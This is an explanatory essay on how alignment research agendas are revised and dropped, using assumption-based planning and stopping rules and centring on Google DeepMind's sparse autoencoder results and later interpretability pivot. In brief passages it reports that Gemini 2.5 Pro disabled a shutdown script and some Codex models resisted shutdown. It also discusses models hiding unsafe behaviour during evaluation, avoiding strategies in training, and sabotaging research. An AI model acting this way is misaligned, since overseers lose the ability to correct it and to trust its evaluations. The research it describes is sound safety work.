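# Revising and dropping alignment research agendas: signposts, stopping rules and the record

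## Assumptions, signposts and stopping rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment research is work on making systems behave this way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats alignment as a technical problem at the core of AI safety, which also includes company procedures and government standards. Evidence is unusually hard to get because, while most AI research has to show that a system can do something, alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under conditions nobody tested.

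An alignment research agenda is a line of work that a group pursues over years because it expects the results to help make AI systems safe. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly catalogue from Arb Research, lists dozens of them, from lie detectors for language models to mathematical theories of what an agent is. Groups also scale back and drop agendas. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, in 2025, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, changed direction more than once between 2017 and 2024. Judging such decisions requires knowing what the group was counting on and whether it had said beforehand what would change its mind.

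### From a research result to a safe system

A theorem or a benchmark score helps make a deployed system safe only if a number of other things are also true, and a group usually cannot check all of them when it starts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote out the whole chain for one agenda. In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judges, and training rewards them accordingly; the hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy. The imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. To argue that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

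1. Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium, where neither could do better by switching strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, continued training keeps its error rate from drifting above ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Even if a mathematician proved claim 2, the agent could still be unsafe. Claim 1 fails, for instance, if the model avoids certain winning strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues write that they do not yet know how to rule this out. A long chain of claims is also less likely to hold than any single claim in it. If a team gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument holds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. As one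 remedy, the paper recommends adding separate arguments for safety that do not depend on the same doubtful claims.

Arguments of this kind are known as alignment safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that they have drifted from practice in the industries they borrow from, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards. This objection bears on whether a chain like this one could justify deployment, but it matters less if the aim is to find out what an agenda depends on. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute uses safety cases for this purpose. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described breaking a safety claim into smaller claims until each one is a problem that several researchers can work on at once.

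Few agendas come with anything so explicit. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website of the Arb Research catalogue, has an entry for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal activations as it runs. The stated case for steering is little more than a list of assumptions, and it uses the word "assume" eight times, the last time after a "maybe". Supporters have to assume, among other things, that deception is hard for models without practice and that models learn roughly human concepts.

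Researchers check the step from the laboratory to real use least. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on deployed systems. Some of this is unavoidable because many agendas aim at systems that do not exist yet, but it means researchers mostly have to assume that results on metrics carry over to deployment. In Navaie's pilot, one person coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, though the sample is too small to establish a rate (the 95% confidence interval runs up to 27.8%). Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations in some substance, but naming a weak assumption does not identify the event that would show it to be failing. Military planners have had a method for identifying such events since the late 1980s.

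### Assumption-based planning

Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces the method of that name to 1987, when he and Morlie Levin worked on a long-range planning problem for the US Army at RAND, an American research institute. Army planners had been extrapolating trends to a most likely future and planning for it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in the RAND report that first documented the method itself, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, objected that in uncertain times even the most likely future will probably not happen. Their method has five steps and begins by identifying the assumptions behind an existing plan.

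Step 1 is to identify the important assumptions. An assumption is "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" on which an organisation's plans or operations rest, and it is important if its negation would force significant changes in them. (Dewar's book calls such assumptions load-bearing.) For example, the Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing to, but this expectation did not count as important because fighting alone would not have changed its operations. The belief that American long-range weapons would work did count, because the doctrine depended on them. The RAND team went through one draft doctrine with the people who wrote it and found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and, in the team's experience, likely to be the most rewarding.

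The method works poorly on plans that avoid hard choices, because those choices are where a plan's assumptions can be seen. When the RAND team tried it on an Army list of every desirable modernisation project, with no limit on cost, the assumptions they found were too general to be useful. A research group that lists everything worth studying has the same problem. Its assumptions start to show when it funds one line of work and turns another down.

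Step 2 is to identify which assumptions are vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the planning horizon, which is the furthest date the plan covers. Without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable, since anything can change eventually. To collect plausible events for the Army, the team asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army's job had become. The questions they chose showed which changes they took seriously.

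Step 3 is to choose signposts. The report defines a signpost as an event, or a level reached by some measure, that "clearly indicates" that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. The main difficulty is deciding whether an indication is clear, which for Dewar and colleagues means both unambiguous and genuine. Take the assumption that the United States would go on acting as the world's policeman. A United Nations intervention in some conflict would count against it, but one intervention proves little, and the team thought that even seven in a row would leave room for doubt. Planners have to judge how many are enough. A genuine indication is one that nobody has staged, unlike an enemy's false radio message. In alignment research, the system under study may itself produce the misleading signal. Navaie points out that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour while researchers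 evaluate it, so passing an evaluation is not always evidence that the model is safe.

Steps 4 and 5 are to define shaping actions and hedging actions, both of which an organisation takes in the current planning cycle. A shaping action aims to control how vulnerable an important assumption is, while a hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. Dewar illustrates the difference with a driver who has a dinner date on Friday and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a mechanic is shaping, and arranging today to borrow the neighbour's car in case the driver's own breaks down is hedging. Either kind of action can wait if the organisation will have enough warning to complete it before the assumption fails, or could still carry it out in time afterwards. Otherwise the organisation should consider acting at once.

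The RAND team conceded that nothing anyone does in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following a single plan for years can't prove it either unless a competing plan runs in parallel. It relied instead on whether planners found the method useful. Nine years later Dewar reported many more applications but had no direct measure of surprises prevented. In one of his examples, his team pointed out to a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The market turned before the company had thought through a downturn. Anecdotes from a method's developer are weak evidence, and in this one the company was only half prepared. The definitions are still useful because they make it possible to state exactly what a group had committed itself to and what it had left open.

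### An invented example: a lie detector

Suppose a team of six has eighteen months to build a lie detector for language models. It trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate honest replies from lies. The easiest lies to collect are those the model tells on request. The team instructs the model to deceive, asks it whether a simple statement is true, and keeps the wrong answers to statements that it otherwise gets right. The team is fictitious, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes probes trained on exactly this kind of data.

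The team's main assumption is that a probe that detects lies told on request will also detect lies nobody asked for. This assumption is load-bearing because the probe is useful only if it detects unrequested lies. It is also vulnerable because the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, or role-playing by the model, rather than lying itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on replies from personas at odds with the facts, and reports failures on role-play as well as spurious correlations.

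A signpost should be specific, because the team could argue about whether almost any result fits a vague one such as "the probe generalises poorly". For example, the team could test the probe in month 15 on three kinds of lie that were absent from its training, with the threshold set so that it flags at most 1% of honest replies. The signpost would be that the probe misses more than half the lies in at least two of the three kinds. The team should also agree in advance who decides which replies are lies, or a bad score will lead to a dispute over labels. Some of the test replies should come from ordinary use, where there are fewer cues that the model is being tested.

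A shaping action would be to add other kinds of lies to the training data now, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. As a hedge, one member could start an archive of labelled conversations for a different detector, such as a second language model that reads the transcript and ignores the activations. If the archive takes six months to build, work on it has to start before the signpost test in month 15, because a failure then would leave only three months. If the test were moved to month 9, a failure would leave nine months, so work on the archive could wait for the result.

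### From signpost to stopping rule

Suppose that at month 15 the probe misses most of the lies in two of the three kinds. The team now has reason to doubt its assumption, but its plan doesn't include a response. It could drop probes, ask for six more months, or decide that the test was too hard. The 1993 method deliberately leaves this choice to leaders. Planners define signposts without reference to any action that might follow.

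A stopping rule is a condition, written before the results are in, under which a group will stop or cut back an agenda. The team could have written that it would stop training probes and move four of its six members to the transcript reader within a month if the probe failed the month-15 test. This rule uses the same threshold as before but adds a commitment to act on the result.

By 2002 the planning theorist Dewar was defining a signpost as a sign that an assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that the organisation needs to act, though he did not say how it should act. Walker and Marchau (2019) describe a successor method, dynamic adaptive planning, in which signposts specify what to monitor and triggers are preset levels at which planners carry out a prepared response. In their example, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport prepares designs for a new runway but starts building only when conditions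 reach the trigger. A stopping rule is a trigger whose prepared response is to stop or shrink the work. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, a paper on adapting Dutch water infrastructure to climate change, assesses signposts and their critical values by measurability, timeliness, reliability, "convincibility" and institutional connectivity. Convincibility may be the hardest criterion for a research group to meet, since the people who have to accept the signal have often spent years on the agenda.

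There are reasonable arguments against committing to a stopping threshold in advance. Early research is noisy, and a threshold chosen before a team knows much can end a good idea because of a bad dataset. A team that learns something unforeseen in month 10 ought to use it. Walker and Marchau allow for that through reassessment, in which planners reopen the whole plan once its basic assumptions no longer hold. But people who have worked on a method for fifteen months are badly placed to judge whether it deserves six more, and they can usually find reasons to continue. Which danger is greater is an empirical question, and the place to look for evidence is in fields that have used stopping rules for longer.

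### Four questions and three labels

Four questions make one group's change of course comparable with another's:

- What did the group assume? Often an outsider has to reconstruct this, because the group never wrote it down.
- What did it observe? This might be a failed experiment, a counterexample, slow progress, or a change in the world outside the laboratory.
- When did it write down its grounds for stopping?
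- What happened to the people and the work? A group may deprioritise an agenda, cutting the effort without ruling out a return, or it may pivot, moving its main effort to another agenda. Either way, some of the tools and staff may carry on elsewhere.

The answer on timing puts each case under one of three labels.

*Rule set in advance* means that a stopping rule existed before the results. The lie-detector team's written commitment to move four people would qualify.

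*Test set in advance* means that the group chose a test and predicted its result, but did not say what it would do if the test failed. The same team would be in this category if it had only announced the month-15 test and predicted a pass.

*Judged afterwards* means that the group first stated its grounds for stopping once it knew the results.

The labels record timing, not merit, since a rule written in advance can be foolish and a late judgement can be sound. Outsiders have little means of telling a late judgement from a rationalisation, however, because they cannot see which results would have led the group to carry on. The labels also depend on what groups publish. If a team agreed a rule in a private document, its decision will look as if it was judged afterwards until somebody releases the document.

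## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside language models, reported that its favoured tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), had performed worse than a much simpler one, the linear probe. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the result in a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, and the team cut back its fundamental work on SAEs at the same time. Outsiders can reconstruct this decision better than most because the team wrote down its assumptions, its predictions and the other results it had weighed.

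### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. Interpreting these numbers, or neurons, one at a time works badly because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, discuss a possible cause. A model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, meaning its own weighted mix of neurons. If that is right, researchers should look for directions, and there may be far more of them than neurons.

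An SAE searches for such directions without any labels. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list of numbers f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training sets W and b, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Researchers call the entries of f latents, and a latent is active when it is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the latents:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

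Each dᵢ is a direction, c is a constant offset, and the directions together form the dictionary. Training looks for the encoder and the dictionary that make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. A larger λ strengthens this effect. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct x exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with latents of 3 and 4, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone, with a latent of 5. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction.

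The SAEs in the March 2025 experiment came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that DeepMind had trained on its Gemma 2 models. They are JumpReLU SAEs, a variant whose penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their sizes.

### Features without an answer key

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) did much to start the wave of work on SAEs. In it, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic presented the method as a path to breaking complex networks down into parts people can understand.

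The loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful, however. Researchers hope that rarely active latents will stand for things people recognise, and many seem to, but nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses. *SAGE* (2024) describes the two flawed options this leaves evaluators. They can use toy models whose features they planted themselves, but the results may not carry over to real models. Or they can use a realistic task whose mechanism is already known in detail, but this requires too much prior knowledge to scale.

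Most developers therefore compared SAEs on measures they could compute, such as reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can easily optimise such measures without understanding the model any better. Automated interpretability scores have a similar weakness. A language model describes what activates a latent, and the score measures how well it can then predict the latent's activity on new text from that description. Smith and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a huge number of latents each detect one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while a few uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction. This SAE would get an excellent average score even though it explained almost nothing.

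### From true features to useful ones

In April 2024 Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do basic science on SAEs. Neel Nanda, the team's leader, later called the initial hopes "very ambitious" in an exchange that Anthropic interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments on the March 2025 post. SAEs were meant to find features nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply and, ideally, decompose a model's activations completely.

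In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, also from April 2024, the team said it was already uncertain how useful SAE research would be for safety, and that interpretability was not yet much use for practical tasks. It had started to look for practical evidence by steering GPT-2 XL, an older language model, towards anger and towards talk of weddings. For anger, adding a single SAE direction worked better than the standard steering vector, producing more angry words for the same damage to the model's general ability to predict text. For weddings, a steering vector made from the SAE directions that looked relevant to a human was clearly worse than the standard one. The team found the results encouraging overall, but said it lacked really good methods for comparing SAEs, apart from slow manual analysis.

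By early 2025 the team had given up on the strongest hope, that current SAEs reveal a model's true concepts, and was not sure that such concepts exist. Weakly active latents often made no sense. Many latents also showed feature absorption, in which a latent for something general does not activate in cases that a more specific latent covers. But an imperfect tool might still be good enough to detect, for example, whether a model is only pretending to be aligned.

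The team's reasoning from there depended on an explicit assumption that if SAEs will eventually serve such ambitious goals, "they should enable us to do something new today". The assumption is debatable, since a technique can be useless until it reaches some level of quality and valuable afterwards, but it gave the team something to check within months. Marks, who disagreed with much of what the team concluded, similarly held that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

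### The experiment on harmful intent

The team wanted an objectively scored task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. It chose to detect harmful user intent in prompts unlike those in the training data.

The standard method for this is a linear probe. It computes a score w·x + b from the activations x, with the weights w and the constant b trained so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. Such a probe is dense, because every number in x can contribute. The team compared it with a sparse SAE probe, which uses only k of the SAE's latents, with k from 1 to 50. In one version, the team picked the k latents whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. Another selection method gave similar results.

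The team expected the SAE probe to beat the dense probe on unfamiliar data, but not on familiar data, where a method trained directly on labels has a natural advantage. A probe can learn accidents of its training set, though it can ignore these given enough examples. It can also learn spurious correlations, which hold throughout one source of data but fail in another, and the true signal, which holds everywhere. A dense probe has enough capacity to pick up subtle spurious correlations. If the SAE had isolated concepts such as danger and violence in single latents, a probe restricted to a few of them should have been more likely to find the true signal.

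The researchers read the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, at layer 20, where probing was most reliable. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other datasets. Both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data contained disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful, such as one that only asks for a text to be put in capitals. The out-of-distribution set used disguises and harmless rewordings that were absent from the training data. The label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

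The team measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1.0.

| | Training | Same sources, unseen | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe on the raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
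| Drop when the probe reads the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop when the probe reads the finetuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar data, which surprised the team. A probe on the single best latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, and with about 20 the SAE probe could fit the training data and handle unseen prompts from the same sources. But its performance dropped on the out-of-distribution set while the linear probe's stayed high, which was the opposite of the prediction.

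The two lower rows of the table are for a probe that reads the SAE's whole reconstruction x̂ instead of x. This probe has no limit on the number of latents, so its losses come from information that the SAE discarded. It lost almost nothing on familiar data. Out of distribution, its AUROC fell by 0.048, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The linear probe had therefore been using some of the discarded information to classify new data.

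The first results disappointed the team, so it looked for ways the comparison might have been unfair. DeepMind had trained the original SAEs on general text without model replies from conversations, so they might have missed features specific to chat. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the existing ones on it. Either approach closed about half the gap between the sparse probes and the linear probe. The reconstruction improved less, recovering about a fifth of what the SAE had lost.

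The linear probes' AUROC of 0.999 also means that no SAE probe could have beaten them by a visible margin. The team had picked a task on which it thought SAEs might have an edge, and learned only by running the experiment that linear probes were already nearly perfect at it. The experiment could still show that SAEs were worse, and it did.

### What the SAEs found in the data

SAEs did help earlier in the project. In a first version of the training data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They found other formatting differences like this and removed them before the final comparison.

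The cleaning also helped the linear probes, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and generalised worse without it. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, because a practitioner who never used one might have ended up with a worse linear probe than the one in the table.

How much this counts in favour of SAEs depends on whether a simpler method would have found the same flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT text. One latent separated the two fairly well but was active mostly on punctuation, and it turned out that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it scored highest, and found punctuation again. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical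 sentences, a latent led them to suspect that some labels were wrong, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A linear probe also turned up such errors. In both cases, though, the researchers noticed the problem through the SAE and only then checked whether a simpler method could have revealed it, which is some advantage for SAEs when nobody knows what to look for.

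### Results from other tasks

Smith and colleagues called their result disheartening but did not think it was enough reason to change research direction. They considered it alongside other projects, three of which had negative results on different tasks.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, whose questions ranged from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the test scores. With plentiful, balanced data, adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score, and an SAE probe did best on validation data for only 14 datasets. The researchers then tried harder conditions that they expected to favour SAEs, cutting the training data to as few as two examples,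 making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half the labels. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these settings. On eight datasets with a deliberate shift between training and test data, linear probes generalised better than SAE probes.

One part of this study shows how much the choice of baseline affects the results. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a learned weighting over all the tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing a method that reads the whole prompt with one that reads only the last token.

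Wu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AxBench* from 500 concepts in the published labels of Gemma Scope's latents. A language model wrote text with and without each concept. Methods had to detect the concept in text, and to steer a Gemma model to include it in answers that stayed fluent and followed the user's instruction. On detection, SAEs averaged an AUROC of about 0.70, while taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.94. On steering, which a language model judged on a scale from 0 to 2, SAEs averaged about 0.17 and a plain written instruction to the model about 0.89.

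Some of this may be the fault of the labels, which a language model had written automatically, so that a latent might not represent what its label claims. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, detection rose to about 0.92 but steering did not improve. (With better selection and labelling, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought SAEs close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common finetuning method.)

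Unlearning aims to make a model lose dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only those that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for the smaller and older of their two Gemma models. Whenever a latent related to biology became active, they forced it to a fixed negative value. Setting it to zero had no effect. In one case study, values around −20 made the model switch to a wrong answer with over 99% confidence, with almost no side effects.

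Removing knowledge on many topics at once took more latents and did more damage. Farrell and colleagues compared the method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which finetunes the model's weights. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE method did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but seemed to disturb the model's prediction of ordinary text less. The comparison was therefore less one-sided than those on probing and steering. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE-based unlearning would need a large change in either how researchers train SAEs or how they intervene with them. Within months, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reached a favourable conclusion about the approach.

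The best result in favour of SAEs came from *Sieve*, a case study that Karvonen, Pai and colleagues published in December 2024 with a company that used a language model to write automated tests for code. The model kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for matching text, although its long instructions prohibited them, and rewriting the instructions made it break other rules. The researchers found latents that detect regular expressions and intervened only when these were active, which worked better than steering with directions from supervised probes. Training the SAEs took only a billion tokens of code and about nine hours on one high-end chip, according to Tilde Research's *sieve_coding*, the page that documents them.

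Smith and colleagues counted this as a real success, but on an easy concept. A regular expression is a distinctive pattern, so an SAE can be expected to give it its own latent, but it is much less clear that an SAE would do the same for harmful intent. The case study had also left out the simple baseline of checking the output for regular expressions and regenerating it if there are any. The company had not put the SAE method into production.

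### Would a perfect SAE have won?

In the same post, Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure of their own prediction. They listed several ways in which it could have failed:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. People who write the labels have their own standards, and even an SAE that had found every concept the model uses might need hundreds of latents to reproduce them.
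- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE has learned the component concepts untidily.
- The dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
- The dictionary may represent spurious patterns as neatly as true ones, which would leave a sparse probe no reason to prefer the true ones.

The team guessed that the truth was a mixture of these explanations. Better training might fix an untidy or incomplete dictionary. But if harmful intent is not made up of a few concepts, the problem is more fundamental, because people will want to detect many things like it.

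Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance to the task, and dropped those that looked spurious. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, much less than the shift had lowered it. In one of these datasets, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in sentences, first in English and then in French translation. The most relevant latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, because it was active on the English words but not the French ones. The latent was narrower than the concept its description suggested, rather than spurious, which supports the view that the SAE learned the concepts untidily.

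Marks took the objection further by disputing Nanda's argument that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better on this task. He thought that even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, sparse probes on its latents might generalise no better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts that people find reasonable. That is a claim about classification, and its failure would count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. Nanda replied that he would have been content if the SAE probes had come a close second, but so large a gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would be to let a person read the latents and remove the irrelevant ones by hand.

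Marks's argument counts against the prediction, which depended on harmful intent being a simple concept as well as on the SAE being good. It counts less against the decision, because a team that wants to detect harmful requests can use the linear probe without knowing why the SAE lost. The argument also doesn't apply to the reconstruction result, since that probe had no limit on the number of latents and a perfect SAE would have lost nothing.

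### How the team decided

Nanda listed what had changed his mind. Attempts to use SAEs for several practical tasks had failed. Defects in SAEs had accumulated, such as absorption, missing features and latents that often fail to respond to what they supposedly detect. The few successes seemed to him either contrived or confined to exploration and discovery. He argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were the advance that people hoped for. He admitted that the team's own experiment was the "more emotionally salient" part of the evidence, and that team members disagreed about how much it should count.

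Several weak results make a strong case only to the extent that they are independent, and these overlapped. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the study of 113 datasets, and Arthur Conmy, who worked on the March experiment, co-wrote the unlearning study. However, *AxBench* came from a separate group at Stanford, and the people involved had little motive to make SAEs look bad, having spent years on them. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their core results on a Llama model with different SAEs. Still, all four negative results used Gemma models and most relied on Gemma Scope, so a flaw peculiar to Gemma Scope would have affected most of the evidence.

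Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has since complained that such evaluations mostly use well-defined tasks with clean labels and little distribution shift. This fairly describes the easier parts of the probing study, but the DeepMind team deliberately changed its data sources, and Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted their labels.

The team concluded that SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and plausibly never would. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but kept them for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. It hoped that others would study the limitations of SAEs rather than keep improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The team itself worked on comparing models before and after further training, on models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and on models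 that reason at length before answering. A broader pivot followed in December 2025.

The team also named two conditions for returning to SAEs: a research direction that looked both important and tractable, or significant progress on the core problems. It mentioned one hopeful sign, the Matryoshka SAE, whose modified loss had substantially reduced absorption. Neither condition has a threshold or a date. The team could easily have set a threshold, such as a sparse probe matching the linear probe on the team's own out-of-distribution set.

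### A test without a rule

The experiment fits the label *test set in advance*. The team chose a task, gave reasons to expect a particular result, and got the opposite. The evidence that the prediction came first is weaker than it could be, since it appears in the same post as the result and no dated earlier version is public. The claim is still believable, because researchers gain little by inventing a prediction that failed.

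Smith and colleagues defined success loosely. They hoped that the SAE would beat the baseline, but would also have taken it as a good sign if the SAE came close while working in a substantially different way. They did not say how close it had to come. A sparse probe with five or more latents closed most of the gap, which an enthusiast could have called a pass, but Nanda considered the remaining gap a failure. Both readings are possible because nobody had set a numerical threshold.

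The team also had not said what it would do if SAEs lost the comparison. The post mentions only one use for a failure, which is that the task could then serve as a benchmark for future SAEs, and that is a reason to continue the work. When the first results were poor, the team put more effort into SAEs by training them on chat data. This was a sensible check on whether the comparison was fair, and it makes the final result more convincing, but a stopping rule would have required the team to decide beforehand how many further attempts to allow.

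The decision to deprioritise SAEs therefore belongs under *judged afterwards*, even though the experiment behind it does not. The team gave its reasons, repeated failures across different tasks with too few successes to offset them, only after it knew about the failures. It had not said beforehand how many tasks would be enough, or how it would weigh a success like *Sieve* against a failure like the one on harmful intent.

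## The turn to pragmatic interpretability and the case against it

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the same team's pivot over the previous year. The team had given up on reverse-engineering neural networks completely, the larger goal that SAEs had served, and turned to problems that bear directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It now measures progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models. By July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Neel Nanda had already gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" for the field to seeing a "high chance of medium big deal".

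### What replaced reverse-engineering

Under the new approach, a project should serve what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal on the way to AGI going well. One example is stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers can rarely study a North Star directly because it concerns future models, so they need a proxy task that tracks it. A task qualifies if success on it would convince the team that they had come closer to the North Star. In one such task, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to discover it.

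The team also decided to try the cheapest methods first. Its own example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there, without having looked at its internals. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with this instruction, so the explanation may not fit every model.)

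Google DeepMind gave two kinds of reason for the change. First, newer models show hints of scheming and other behaviour that researchers previously had to imagine, and most interpretability techniques work poorly on the long reasoning and tool use involved. Second, ambitious work had disappointed the team. SAEs still left a large reconstruction error, and larger SAEs revealed new concepts that had been hidden in that error. When a researcher disables one component of a network, other components also compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled component did. The team did not rule out complete reverse-engineering, which it called one bet among several, but it wanted supporters of that approach to show results on tasks like everyone else.

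It cited no earlier statement of how much progress it had expected by what date. This pivot therefore also belongs under *judged afterwards*.

### What the team learned from its 2024 measurements

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured them mainly by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. It now called this a significant tactical error. It felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. Nanda made the same admission about the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement.

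The numbers had improved during that time. An error of zero would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a smaller, non-zero error meant for anything people wanted to do with SAEs. For the same reason, no plausible value of the measure could have counted against the agenda, so it could not act as a signpost.

Results on proxy tasks were clearer. Nanda reported that SAEs do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of. The team admitted that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept such as a model's awareness of being tested. But in Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

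The team argued that good proxy tasks have become available only recently, because models now behave in more interesting ways. That is true of evaluation awareness, but the team could have run its March 2025 experiment on harmful intent sooner, since it needed only a Gemma 2 model and the Gemma Scope SAEs, which the team had published by August 2024.

### The beliefs the team calls load-bearing

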